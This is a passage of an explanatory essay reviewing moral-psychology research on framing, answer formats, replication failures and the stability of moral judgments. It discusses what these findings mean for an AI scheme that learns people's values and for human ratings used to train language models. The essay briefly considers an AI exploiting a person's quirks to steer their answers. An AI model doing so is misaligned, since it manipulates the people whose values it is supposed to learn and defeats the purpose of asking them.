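One argument for joint evaluation is that it gives people more information. But a doctor or a railway worker usually faces one case at a time, and in a questionnaire somebody has to choose the comparison. Armstrong's scheme also requires choosing comparisons, but only between situations that differ in one respect, which avoids some of this problem. The killings in Landy and colleagues' pairs differ in two respects, so under the scheme, how people weigh the two against each other would have to be worked out from separate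 answers.

### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

The answer format also affects that balance. Landy and colleagues compared three ways of asking about their pairs of killings. Some people chose the act that was more morally right, and others rated each act on a scale. The third method, called matching, was like the fill-in version of the highway safety problem. People supplied a missing number of lives that would make the two acts equally right.

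For example, suppose someone writes that a direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as an indirect one that saves five. That answer counts as preferring the direct killing when it saves 100. If all three methods measured the same thing, respondents should prefer the direct killing equally often under each. The table gives the average share of pairs in which they did, for each method.

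| Comparison | People | Choice or rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and matching, different people | 97 | 60% | 92% |
| Rating and matching, different people | 93 | 53% | 93% |
| Same people, about two weeks apart | 134 | 53% | 86% |

Choice and rating gave nearly the same result, but matching gave a very different one. The last row rules out differences in the groups' views as the explanation. Random changes of mind over two weeks can't explain it either, because they would not all go in one direction. People who said they trusted their intuitions were somewhat more prone to these reversals (correlation 0.24).

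A related experiment on the poster asked some people whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50, and asked others how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right. The first group approved in an average of 4.0 of six scenarios. The second group's answers implied approval in an average of 5.6.

Both tasks that require a number rest on the assumption that some number would be enough. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify a violent killing can't answer accurately except by writing an absurdly large figure. Part of the gap may therefore come from people who reject the trade but have to give a number anyway.

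Anchoring could also contribute. If a person sees the five and has to fill in the number for the direct killing, the five may pull their answer well below 100. If they see the 100 and have to fill in the number for the indirect killing, the 100 may pull their answer up to, say, 60. That would imply that an indirect killing has to save 60 people to be as good as a direct killing that saves 100, so saving five isn't enough. In both versions, an answer too close to the visible number makes the person appear to favour the direct killing. This is only a possible explanation, but if it is right, the 92% is weaker evidence of how people value lives than it seems.

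The difference between formats appears in medical cases as well as violent ones. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports three studies, with 500 people, that used pairs of treatments. In each pair, one treatment worked better and the other gave patients a better quality of life. People gave more priority to effectiveness in matching than in choice or rating, and when they saw the treatments together rather than one after the other.

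The highway safety problem suggests that correcting for the effect of answer format would be hard, because the same format can push people in different directions. Choice and matching violated procedure invariance there too, but people gave more weight to saving lives when they chose than when they filled in a number, the opposite of what Landy and colleagues found. Both results fit the explanation that a straight choice favours whatever people think matters most, which is saving lives when the alternative is money and the ban on violent killing when the alternative is saving lives. The medical result fits less well if people think that whether a treatment works matters more than how patients feel.

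Pricing can produce yet another ranking. The Las Vegas gamblers chose two bets about equally often but usually asked a higher price for the riskier one, and Ariely and colleagues could raise the price people asked for listening to a noise without making it rank as more annoying. None of these formats is neutral. Choosing encourages people to look for one decisive reason, matching requires them to accept a rate of exchange, and separate ratings leave them to supply their own standard of comparison. A designer would need a view about how much the number of lives should count against the way the victim dies before calling any format correct, and the questions were supposed to find that out.

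In Armstrong's scheme, the answer format mainly causes problems for the weights. Most people would presumably agree, in any format, that saving 100 people is better than saving five and that a less violent killing is less bad than a more violent one. The scheme could record both partial preferences correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of options, depending on whether it took the strengths of those preferences from people's choices or from numbers they filled in.

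## Distance, abstraction and surroundings: effects that mostly failed to replicate

Psychologists have also reported that moral answers depend on how distant a case seems and on what people happen to be smelling, drinking or feeling when they judge it, but most of these effects have shrunk or vanished in larger experiments. If they had all held up, an AI following Armstrong's scheme would have to correct for a very long list of influences.

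### Near and distant wrongs

According to construal-level theory, people picture distant things more abstractly than near ones. For example, they think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. The theory covers distance in time and space, social distance (how different another person is from oneself) and how unlikely an event is.

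Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, applied the theory to morality. Suppose a brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception and keep it secret. Moral principles are abstract, so under the theory, people who picture the case from a distance should see it simply as incest, while people who picture it close up should also notice the precautions and judge it less harshly. Eyal and colleagues found that people condemned such acts more when they imagined them further away in time or from another person's viewpoint. People also judged good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, to be more virtuous when they imagined them further away in time.

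Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite when they tried to produce abstract thinking directly. They asked half of 34 students why they would look after their health, then why that reason mattered, and so on. The other half answered a similar chain of "how" questions. All the students then judged the incest case and three others, including one about a woman who cuts up an old flag for cleaning rags. The "how" group judged more harshly, with an average condemnation of 3.67 against 2.55 on a scale that went up to 5, although the "why" questions should have led to more abstract thinking and so harsher judgments. Three more experiments had results in the same direction, and when Gong and Medin repeated one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments on time, their students judged wrongs nearer in time more harshly.

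Gong and Medin suggest that concrete thinking makes an act more vivid. They also wonder whether their American students saw the contraception and the secrecy as poor excuses, while Eyal and colleagues' Israeli participants accepted them as mitigating details.

Chance could explain some of the conflict. With two groups of 17, the difference between them must reach a d of about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is close to zero, any significant results will be large flukes, which can go in either direction. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Gong and Medin's results, because five in a row agreed.

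Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated three of the Israeli experiments and one of the American ones in Belgrade, using both teams' materials. They then pooled their data with the other laboratories'. The effects below are standardised differences, much like d. A positive number means that distance or abstract thinking made judgments more extreme, as the theory predicts.

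| What the experimenters varied | Belgrade | All laboratories together |
|---|---|---|
| Time, bad acts | −0.06 (116 people) | −0.07 (210 people) |
| Own or another person's viewpoint, bad acts | 0.62 (105) | 0.62 (145) |
| Time, good acts | −0.26 (84) | 0.06 (131) |
| "How" or "why" questions, bad acts | −0.68 (48) | −0.34 (163) |

Distance in time had no reliable effect. The viewpoint result supports the theory, but the result for "how" and "why" questions contradicts it, so abstraction can't explain both. The viewpoint result might have a simpler cause, because the instructions for the distant version told people to think about somebody they knew and to judge from a third-person viewpoint. Some people may have reported how strict that person would be instead of giving their own opinion.

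### The multilab test

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's first step, from distance to abstraction, on a much larger scale. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people and randomly assigned each to one of four experiments. All four used the same list of everyday activities, with two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", people could pick "putting a key in the lock" or the more abstract "securing the house". The score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose.

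The experiments on time and space repeated well-known studies from 1998 and 2006. The researchers found no suitable original study to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same designs.

| Distance | Near and far versions | New d (95% interval) | Original d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 (0.18 to 1.66) |
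| Space | A new flat just outside one's own city or outside a distant one | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 (0.06 to 1.03) |
| Social | A person much like oneself or a very different one | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | None |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | None |

Only time had a reliable effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 when they imagined next year and 9.1 when they imagined tomorrow. Even this result is fragile, because the interval includes zero once the analysis excludes people who could not say afterwards which version they had read. Only five of the 19 activities showed the effect, and five others showed the reverse. Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this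 small, but the typical earlier study of distance and abstraction had 70.

In a separate check, participants rated the far versions as much more distant than the near ones, with d ranging from 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood, so weak materials do not explain the failure. The measure also responds to at least one manipulation, since scores in earlier tests rose sharply (d = 1.42) when people were told outright to think abstractly.

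The effect of social distance was the largest of the four, but it was the opposite of the prediction. People described the actions of someone like themselves *more* abstractly. This turned out to be due to a flaw in the measure. The abstract descriptions also tend to be more pleasant ("securing the house" sounds nicer than "putting a key in the lock"), and people apparently chose flattering descriptions for those they had a lot in common with. When the researchers controlled for pleasantness, the effect fell to 0.006 (−0.05 to 0.07). The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, so a very small effect of time may be real.

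Other evidence suggests the problem goes well beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, drew 20 published studies of the theory at random and repeated each with 2.5 times as many people, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2 at most. Calderon and colleagues also describe a recent reanalysis of the older literature, which had seemed to show a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. Correcting for publication bias brought the estimate close to zero.

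But Calderon and colleagues asked people to describe locking doors and painting rooms, not to judge right and wrong. Their results undermine the theory's explanation of why distance should make moral judgments harsher, but distance could still affect those judgments in some other way. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* sets out an evolutionary argument that people should condemn nearby wrongs more than distant ones, because speaking out against a local offender does more to protect them and their reputation. Because the two theories predict opposite effects, a small study can find support for one of them whichever direction its results happen to go.

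Distance might also change which facts people consider important. In an experiment with roughly 150 participants, *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* reports no overall difference between the near and far conditions in how harshly people judged a man. But when he had a longer-range intention, ratings of his responsibility rose by 1.83 points in the far condition, compared with 0.83 in the near condition. A result this subtle needs to be tested in a much larger sample before anyone relies on it.

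If people think distance itself matters morally, they would not be mistaken to change their answer when the distance changes, and an AI building their values from those answers should record the change.

### Disgust, cleanliness and mood

Disgust that has nothing to do with the case being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, seems to have little or no effect on moral judgments. Many psychologists once thought it could make judgments harsher, because people would mistake it for disgust at the act. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19). The effect was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimate to −0.01.

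Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a stronger effect than disgusting pictures, so the most promising remaining result came from a 2011 experiment with taste. Its 57 participants drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water and then judged six cases, including a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. Those who drank the tonic judged much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22).

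Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 repetitions of this experiment, with 1,137 people. The tonic was certainly disgusting, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7. But it had almost no effect on how wrong people thought the acts were, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Drink | Average wrongness |
|---|---|
| Bitter tonic | 70.7 |
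| Water | 68.9 |
| Fruit punch | 71.3 |

One of the analyses did find a statistically significant difference between the tonic and water groups. Disgust probably doesn't explain it, since the people who drank the punch were at least as harsh as those who drank the tonic.

The original data also gave reason to doubt the effect. *From the GRIM archive* (2025), a reanalysis of those data, reports that participants rated how appalling each act was as well as how immoral. The published article never mentioned the "appalling" ratings, on which the drinks had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.091).

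A 2008 experiment reported that people judged wrongs more leniently after washing their hands. Landy and Goodwin describe a later replication that found no difference, although it was large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting the original effect. They also describe two experiments in which people who saw disgusting pictures judged no differently from people who saw neutral pictures or pictures that were unpleasant in some other way. This is modest evidence against an effect of bad mood in general.

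Disgust does seem to matter as a trait. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled data from 72,443 people and found that more easily disgusted people tend to condemn more (r = 0.23). The correlation can't show which causes which, and Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more disgusting behaviour. Either way, the difference between people is lasting, and a scheme for learning their values should preserve it.

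### Answering in a foreign language

Some people will approve of pushing the man off the footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language, but not when they read it in their native one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 46 samples with 9,672 people and found that a foreign language made answers more utilitarian (more willing to accept a harm that prevents a greater one). The overall effect was 0.23 on a measure close to d, but it depended on the type of case:

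- 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as Push
- 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas such as Switch
- 0.12 for everyday moral judgments

Only the first of these three was statistically reliable. If opinion were otherwise evenly divided, an effect of 0.32 would be equivalent to 57% support in the foreign language and 43% in the native one. The effect for impersonal dilemmas also varied with answer format, from 0.27 when people used a rating scale to 0.05 when they answered yes or no.

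Other reviews also find the effect in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, but disagree about its size and who shows it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites another pooled analysis that found the effect only in personal dilemmas, where it was below the conventional threshold for a "small" effect. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the effect for footbridge cases and found fewer utilitarian choices among people who knew the foreign language better. But Teitelbaum Dorfman and Barttfeld, in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 studies and concluded that proficiency rarely makes a difference.

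According to *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, direct tests found that a foreign language can reduce distress at the idea of pushing someone, but that this reduction does not explain the change in answers. A foreign language may instead change which reasons and norms come readily to mind. If so, neither language is clearly the better guide to a bilingual person's values. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) notes that a foreign language improves decisions in some contexts, by reducing emotional biases, and worsens them in others, by making people less sensitive to social norms.

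### What a question-writer can rely on

Nearly all the dependable effects come from the wording and order of the questions and from the answer format. An irrelevant number is less certain to change answers, at least when those answers are verdicts.

A question-writer would gain little by setting a case next year instead of tomorrow, or by controlling the smell of the room. "How" and "why" exercises might have some effect, but the evidence comes from small samples and contradicts the theory that inspired them. The choice of language has a modest effect on bilingual people's answers to dilemmas like Push, but no reliable effect on their answers to most other moral questions.

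This is good news for Armstrong's scheme, in which the short interventions can include something on a background television. An AI could leave many features of the setting out of its estimates without making them much less accurate, and it would have fewer hidden ways to steer the answers. But these experiments measure averages over many people. If a bitter taste made some people harsher and others more lenient, the effects would cancel out in the average. An AI that knew one person very well might still find a quirk to exploit.

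## How often the same person gives a different answer

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so anyone who wants to know one person's values also needs to know how often that person's answers change, and why. The person might be wavering at random, responding to a change in the question, or acting on a reason they thought of later.

### What group percentages leave open

Suppose a share p of people choose an option under one wording and a share q choose it under another. Let a be the share who would choose it both times. Then p − a would choose it only under the first wording and q − a only under the second, so the share who would switch is

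p + q − 2a

A between-subjects experiment measures p and q but not a. We know that a can't be larger than p or q, which makes the share of switchers at least the difference between them. We also know that a can't be negative, and that the people who choose the option at least once (p + q − a) can't exceed 100%. Together these limits give

|p − q| ≤ share who switch ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

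| Result | p and q | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| DeKay's standard wordings | 24% and 48% | 24% | 72% |
| McDonald and colleagues, corrected, around an even split | 55% and 45% | 10% | 100% |
| No effect, evenly split | 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% |

The highest figures are unlikely, because they require many people to move against the general trend. For 94% of people to switch in the disease problem, 22% would have to prefer the gamble when they read about lives saved and the certain programme when they read about deaths. If nobody moves that way, 50% of people switch, which is the minimum.

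The bounds also count people who would have changed their answer anyway. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone answers the disease problem at random, with a 72% probability of choosing the certain programme under "saved" and 22% under "die". If the same people answered both versions, 62% would give different answers, but so would 40% if they answered the "saved" version twice. To find out how many individuals a wording sways, researchers need to know how often people change their answer when the wording stays the same.

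In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that between-subjects experiments alone can't show how much framing affects people's moral judgments, or whether it makes those judgments unreliable. They tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Their claim that all earlier work on moral framing used between-subjects designs seems too strong, since McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with within-subjects designs.

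### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong next measured how often people change their answers to an unchanged question. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), they asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save five people. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, to make the repetition harder to notice. After another week, 241 of the participants answered a third time.

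A reversal is a change of answer from one side of the midpoint to the other.

| Act that causes one death | Reversed, first to second week | Reversed, second to third week |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting poisonous gas into a smaller room | 20% | 16% |
| Luring a shark towards a lone swimmer | 16% | 17% |
| Cutting a fellow hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 16% | 15% |
| Smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 12% | 10% |
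| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 10% | 7% |
| Killing a patient for his organs | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 14% | 12% |

The average reversal between the first and second weeks was 3.6 points out of a possible 6, and few reversals were small steps across the middle of the scale. People were least consistent about the gas and shark cases, which have the same structure as Switch, and most consistent about the footbridge and transplant cases. Similarly, judgments of Switch moved easily in the order experiments, while judgments of Push did not.

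The changes were spread across many participants. Over the first two weeks, 46% reversed no answers, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each answer, these figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%.

The average correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings followed the first perfectly. That is slightly below the 0.70 that psychologists often treat as adequate for a questionnaire, and one person in seven still reversed their answer to a typical dilemma. An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found 0.66, but for each person's average over five dilemmas, which should be steadier than a single answer.

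In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas and their answers to two questionnaires of moral statements were all about equally stable. The dilemmas are meant to be difficult, and Rehren had expected people to waver more about them. A designer therefore could not expect much steadier answers just by replacing trolley cases with general statements about right and wrong.

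### Wavering and changes of mind

A reversal is no cause for concern if the person has thought of a better reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong assumed that a change based on reasons should usually last, and used the third week to test whether the changes did. They found that people who had reversed their answer between the first two weeks had about five times the odds of reversing it again by the third. They concluded that the changes generally did not persist.

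That conclusion seems a little too strong. Given the overall reversal rates, odds five times as high mean that very roughly a third of the people who had reversed an answer reversed it again, compared with about 9% of those who had kept their answer the first time. Most reversals therefore probably lasted at least another week.

We can compare that third with what pure wavering would produce. Suppose someone answers yes with a fixed probability y each week, regardless of their earlier answers. The chance of a reversal between the first two weeks is 2y(1 − y). The chance of a reversal followed by a second one is

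y(1 − y)y + (1 − y)y(1 − y) = y(1 − y)

This is exactly half of the first figure for any y. If people were only wavering, they would therefore undo half of all reversals the following week, or slightly fewer because some answers would land on the midpoint. If every reversal were a lasting change of mind, people who had reversed would be no more likely than anyone else to do so again. People actually undid a third, which suggests a mixture of the two, with more wavering than lasting change.

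Other evidence suggests that reasons explain only a minority of the changes. Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with others between sessions, but only 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. These people accounted for about 19% of the reversals, though this figure is rough because people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their answers. Two other measures of reflective thinking had only weak effects, in opposite directions.

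These results also provide a baseline for judging how much changing a question changes the answers. When Landy and colleagues had the same people answer in two formats, they found a 33-point gap, so at least 33% of the answers changed. That is more than twice the 14% average for an unchanged question, though the pairs and scales were different.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers who want to teach an AI people's moral preferences often ask people to choose between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this format by asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them harder to recognise.

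The larger of the two experiments had usable data from 52 people. In three of the repeated pairs, one patient had a clear advantage, and more than 99% of answers favoured that patient. Each person made the same choice about 99% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had no dependants, had waited only three years and was obese. The answers split 53% to 47%.

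On the controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Across both experiments, Boerstler and colleagues put the figure at around 10% to 18%. Two answers from the same person differ more often than this. Someone who chooses the first patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some people wavered much more than others, which lowers the average chance of two answers differing to about 19% for the pair described above. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time they saw a given pair, for all six pairs.

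Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

The difficulty of the choice explains more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained, and added up the weights to give each patient a priority score. People changed their answers more often when their scores for the two patients were close (the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43). Some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case changing their answer would not be inconsistent, even though the choice matters a great deal to the patients.

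Changes in a person's answers can still show how strong a preference is. Someone who picks the first patient 14 times out of 20 probably has a weak preference for that patient, but if they were asked only once, the preference would look as strong as one that never changes. This is a serious problem for anyone who asks each question once, because close cases best show how a person trades one feature against another.

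Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of pairs. Some mismatch was inevitable, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions made the same prediction for 89% of pairs. The difference between the two percentages reflects real inconsistency in people's answers, but random wavering could cause it even if their priorities stayed the same.

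Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person did. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as much data as the models used to compare people with themselves, so they should have been more precise.

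### Drift over two weeks

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found some evidence that people's priorities change. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions with similar kidney questions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on difficult pairs.

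Models of the same person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12). If people only wavered around fixed priorities, the length of the gap should make no difference. The decline therefore suggests some drift in priorities, but not much over periods of up to two weeks.

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their models. The 153 people in the less stable half on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. AI models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people in the more stable half on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the less stable group also got worse as the training answers got older.

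The more stable group also changed, with each person gradually relying more over the sessions on the feature they already considered most important. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should ignore a change caused by fatigue but follow one that reflects a better-formed preference. The recorded choices could be identical in both cases, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

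In Armstrong's scheme, averaging a person's predicted answers over a week would smooth out random wavering, but it would also mix a considered new view with the view it replaced.

### Ratings used to train language models

The same problem affects the ratings that companies use to train AI models. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for it in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people rate chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, another in which they rate how harmful a user's request is. In 44 cases in PRISM, the same person rated the same reply to the same message at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

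| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rating depends on what the person is thinking about at the time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
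| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though here an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers do not show how common each type is among all ratings. The classification also depends on their judgment of the content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but a rater who misunderstood the scale might have given the same three scores.

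Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to differently worded requests in PluriHarms, using three pairs that they judged equivalent in meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but differed by more than 30 points in 17%. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

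Wording may not have caused all of these differences. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how often people would have changed their ratings even if the wording had stayed the same. Some of the supposedly equivalent requests also contained different information. One asked how a security researcher would take an app apart without exploiting it, while its counterpart came from someone who claimed to be studying security testing. A rater could reasonably trust one more than the other. The researchers also ran their own survey with small changes of wording, in which two of only 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings.

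Inconsistency could still have large consequences for training. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. If their inconsistency were only random noise around the same opinions, the two halves should have had similar averages.

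Part of this pattern may come from the scale. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100, even if they barely read the requests, has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions and keep some who condemn nearly everything. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering the ratings this way would produce a better model.

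## Whether these effects discredit the answers

Removing inconsistent raters makes sense only if inconsistency is a sign of bad judgment. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote several of the studies described earlier, argues that framing effects give everyone a reason to distrust their immediate moral judgments. He is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs need no support from any other belief. Stuart Armstrong's scheme is meant to find out what a person values, which may differ from what is right, so it is not a form of intuitionism. But it relies on the same quick judgments and has little else to check them against.

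### From framing to unreliability

Sinnott-Armstrong uses "framing" broadly, to cover the order of questions as well as their wording. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People's moral judgments of a case vary with features that make no moral difference.
2. Two incompatible judgments of the same case cannot both be right.
3. A way of judging that often produces incompatible judgments is therefore often wrong, which makes it unreliable.
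4. People who know this should not trust such judgments without independent support.

If this conclusion is correct, a particular judgment can still be right, and a good argument can still justify it, but seeming right is not enough reason to trust it.

Deciding that a feature makes no moral difference is itself a moral judgment. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked about a traveller who can save several captives by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 19% thought there was a duty to shoot when the traveller was "you", and 53% when he was "Jim". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this change as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, doubts that it is irrelevant, because people know things about their own motives, abilities and likely distress that they don't know about Jim's. Defenders of intuition make a similar point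 about wording, which may hint at what the speaker thinks. McDonald and colleagues reply that these defenders would have to show this for each experiment, and that different answers to truly equivalent descriptions would still be a problem.

The claim that incompatible judgments can't both be right is easier to apply to verdicts than to choices. "Diverting the trolley is wrong" contradicts "diverting the trolley is not wrong", so at least one is mistaken, even if nobody knows which. But a person who picks the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under another may think both options are acceptable. This can't fully explain the answers to the disease problem, because it would mean that at least half of the original respondents were more or less indifferent about a choice affecting 600 lives.

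### How much unreliability is too much

Even reliable faculties such as eyesight make mistakes, so the argument depends on how often framing changes a judgment. Demaree-Cotton objects that Sinnott-Armstrong called the probability of error large without estimating it. She estimated it from published experiments by taking the difference between the percentages of people who gave the same answer under each framing. In one experiment, people judged two cases in which a man selling a car lies about a defect, one with a stranger as the buyer and one with a friend. Of those who judged the stranger case first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who judged the friend case first. She concluded that there was a 22% chance that order had determined a given person's answer.

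Across 30 statistically significant effects, a different wording or question order would have changed about 20% of judgments on average and left roughly 80% the same. Demaree-Cotton tentatively thinks this makes such judgments reliable enough for some initial trust. For comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a belief too doubtful to be justified has a 45% chance of being false.

McDonald and colleagues, a team that includes Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people who would switch answers, not the probability that framing determined a randomly chosen person's answer. The 80% is therefore a maximum. They also object that the figure doesn't show how the effect varies between people. Framing might determine a fifth of everyone's judgments, or nearly all the judgments of a fifth of people, and Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the experiments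 can't distinguish these possibilities. In the second case, an AI learning the values of someone in that fifth would be relying on judgments determined almost entirely by framing.

The figure also depends on which experiments are included. Of the 30 effects, four come from changing "you" to a named person and the rest from question order, so none compares "saved" with "die". Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice rather than a moral judgment. By her method, the original results for that problem would give a figure of at most 50%, well below 80%.

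Even so, the two sides disagree less about the size of the effects than about how much error people should tolerate. McDonald and colleagues' published average implies a gap of about 22 points on an evenly divided question, almost the same as Demaree-Cotton's 20. After McDonald and colleagues correct for publication bias, the gap falls to about 10.

In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) adds that the 80% measures consistency, and a person can be consistently wrong. Inconsistency does, however, set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose that a share s of people would change their verdict with the presentation, and that the two presentations are equally common. Everyone in that group is wrong under one of them, so the share of wrong verdicts is at least

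s / 2

If framing changes 20% of people's verdicts, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong, and if it changes 50%, at least 25% are wrong. It would have to change 90% to guarantee an error rate of at least 45%. Even if it changed everyone's verdict, we could not conclude from this that people are wrong more than half the time.

A lower error rate may still be too high when mistakes do serious harm. McDonald and colleagues point out that moral mistakes can break up friendships and families. A 10% error rate might be tolerable in an opinion survey but not in an AI that acts on the answers for years.

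Real questions can also combine several influences. If each of three independent influences had a 20% chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did so would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). Demaree-Cotton raised this problem but knew of no experiments on how influences combine. The influences might overlap or cancel out.

### Irrelevant causes and good reasoning

Demaree-Cotton later gave up an assumption behind her own estimate. In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, she argues that a judgment can depend on an irrelevant factor and still result from good reasoning. For example, an experimenter might make someone angry before showing them a story. The anger makes them take the story seriously, so they think carefully about who suffers and why, and conclude that the main character acted wrongly. Had they been cheered up instead, they would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly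 judged the act permissible. Their judgment depends on the anger, but their careful reasoning still justifies it.

Every moral belief depends on many accidents, such as where a person was born, just as these answers depend on wording and question order. So to discredit the answers, critics need to show that these influences work by damaging people's reasoning, as wishful thinking does, and not only that their effects are large.

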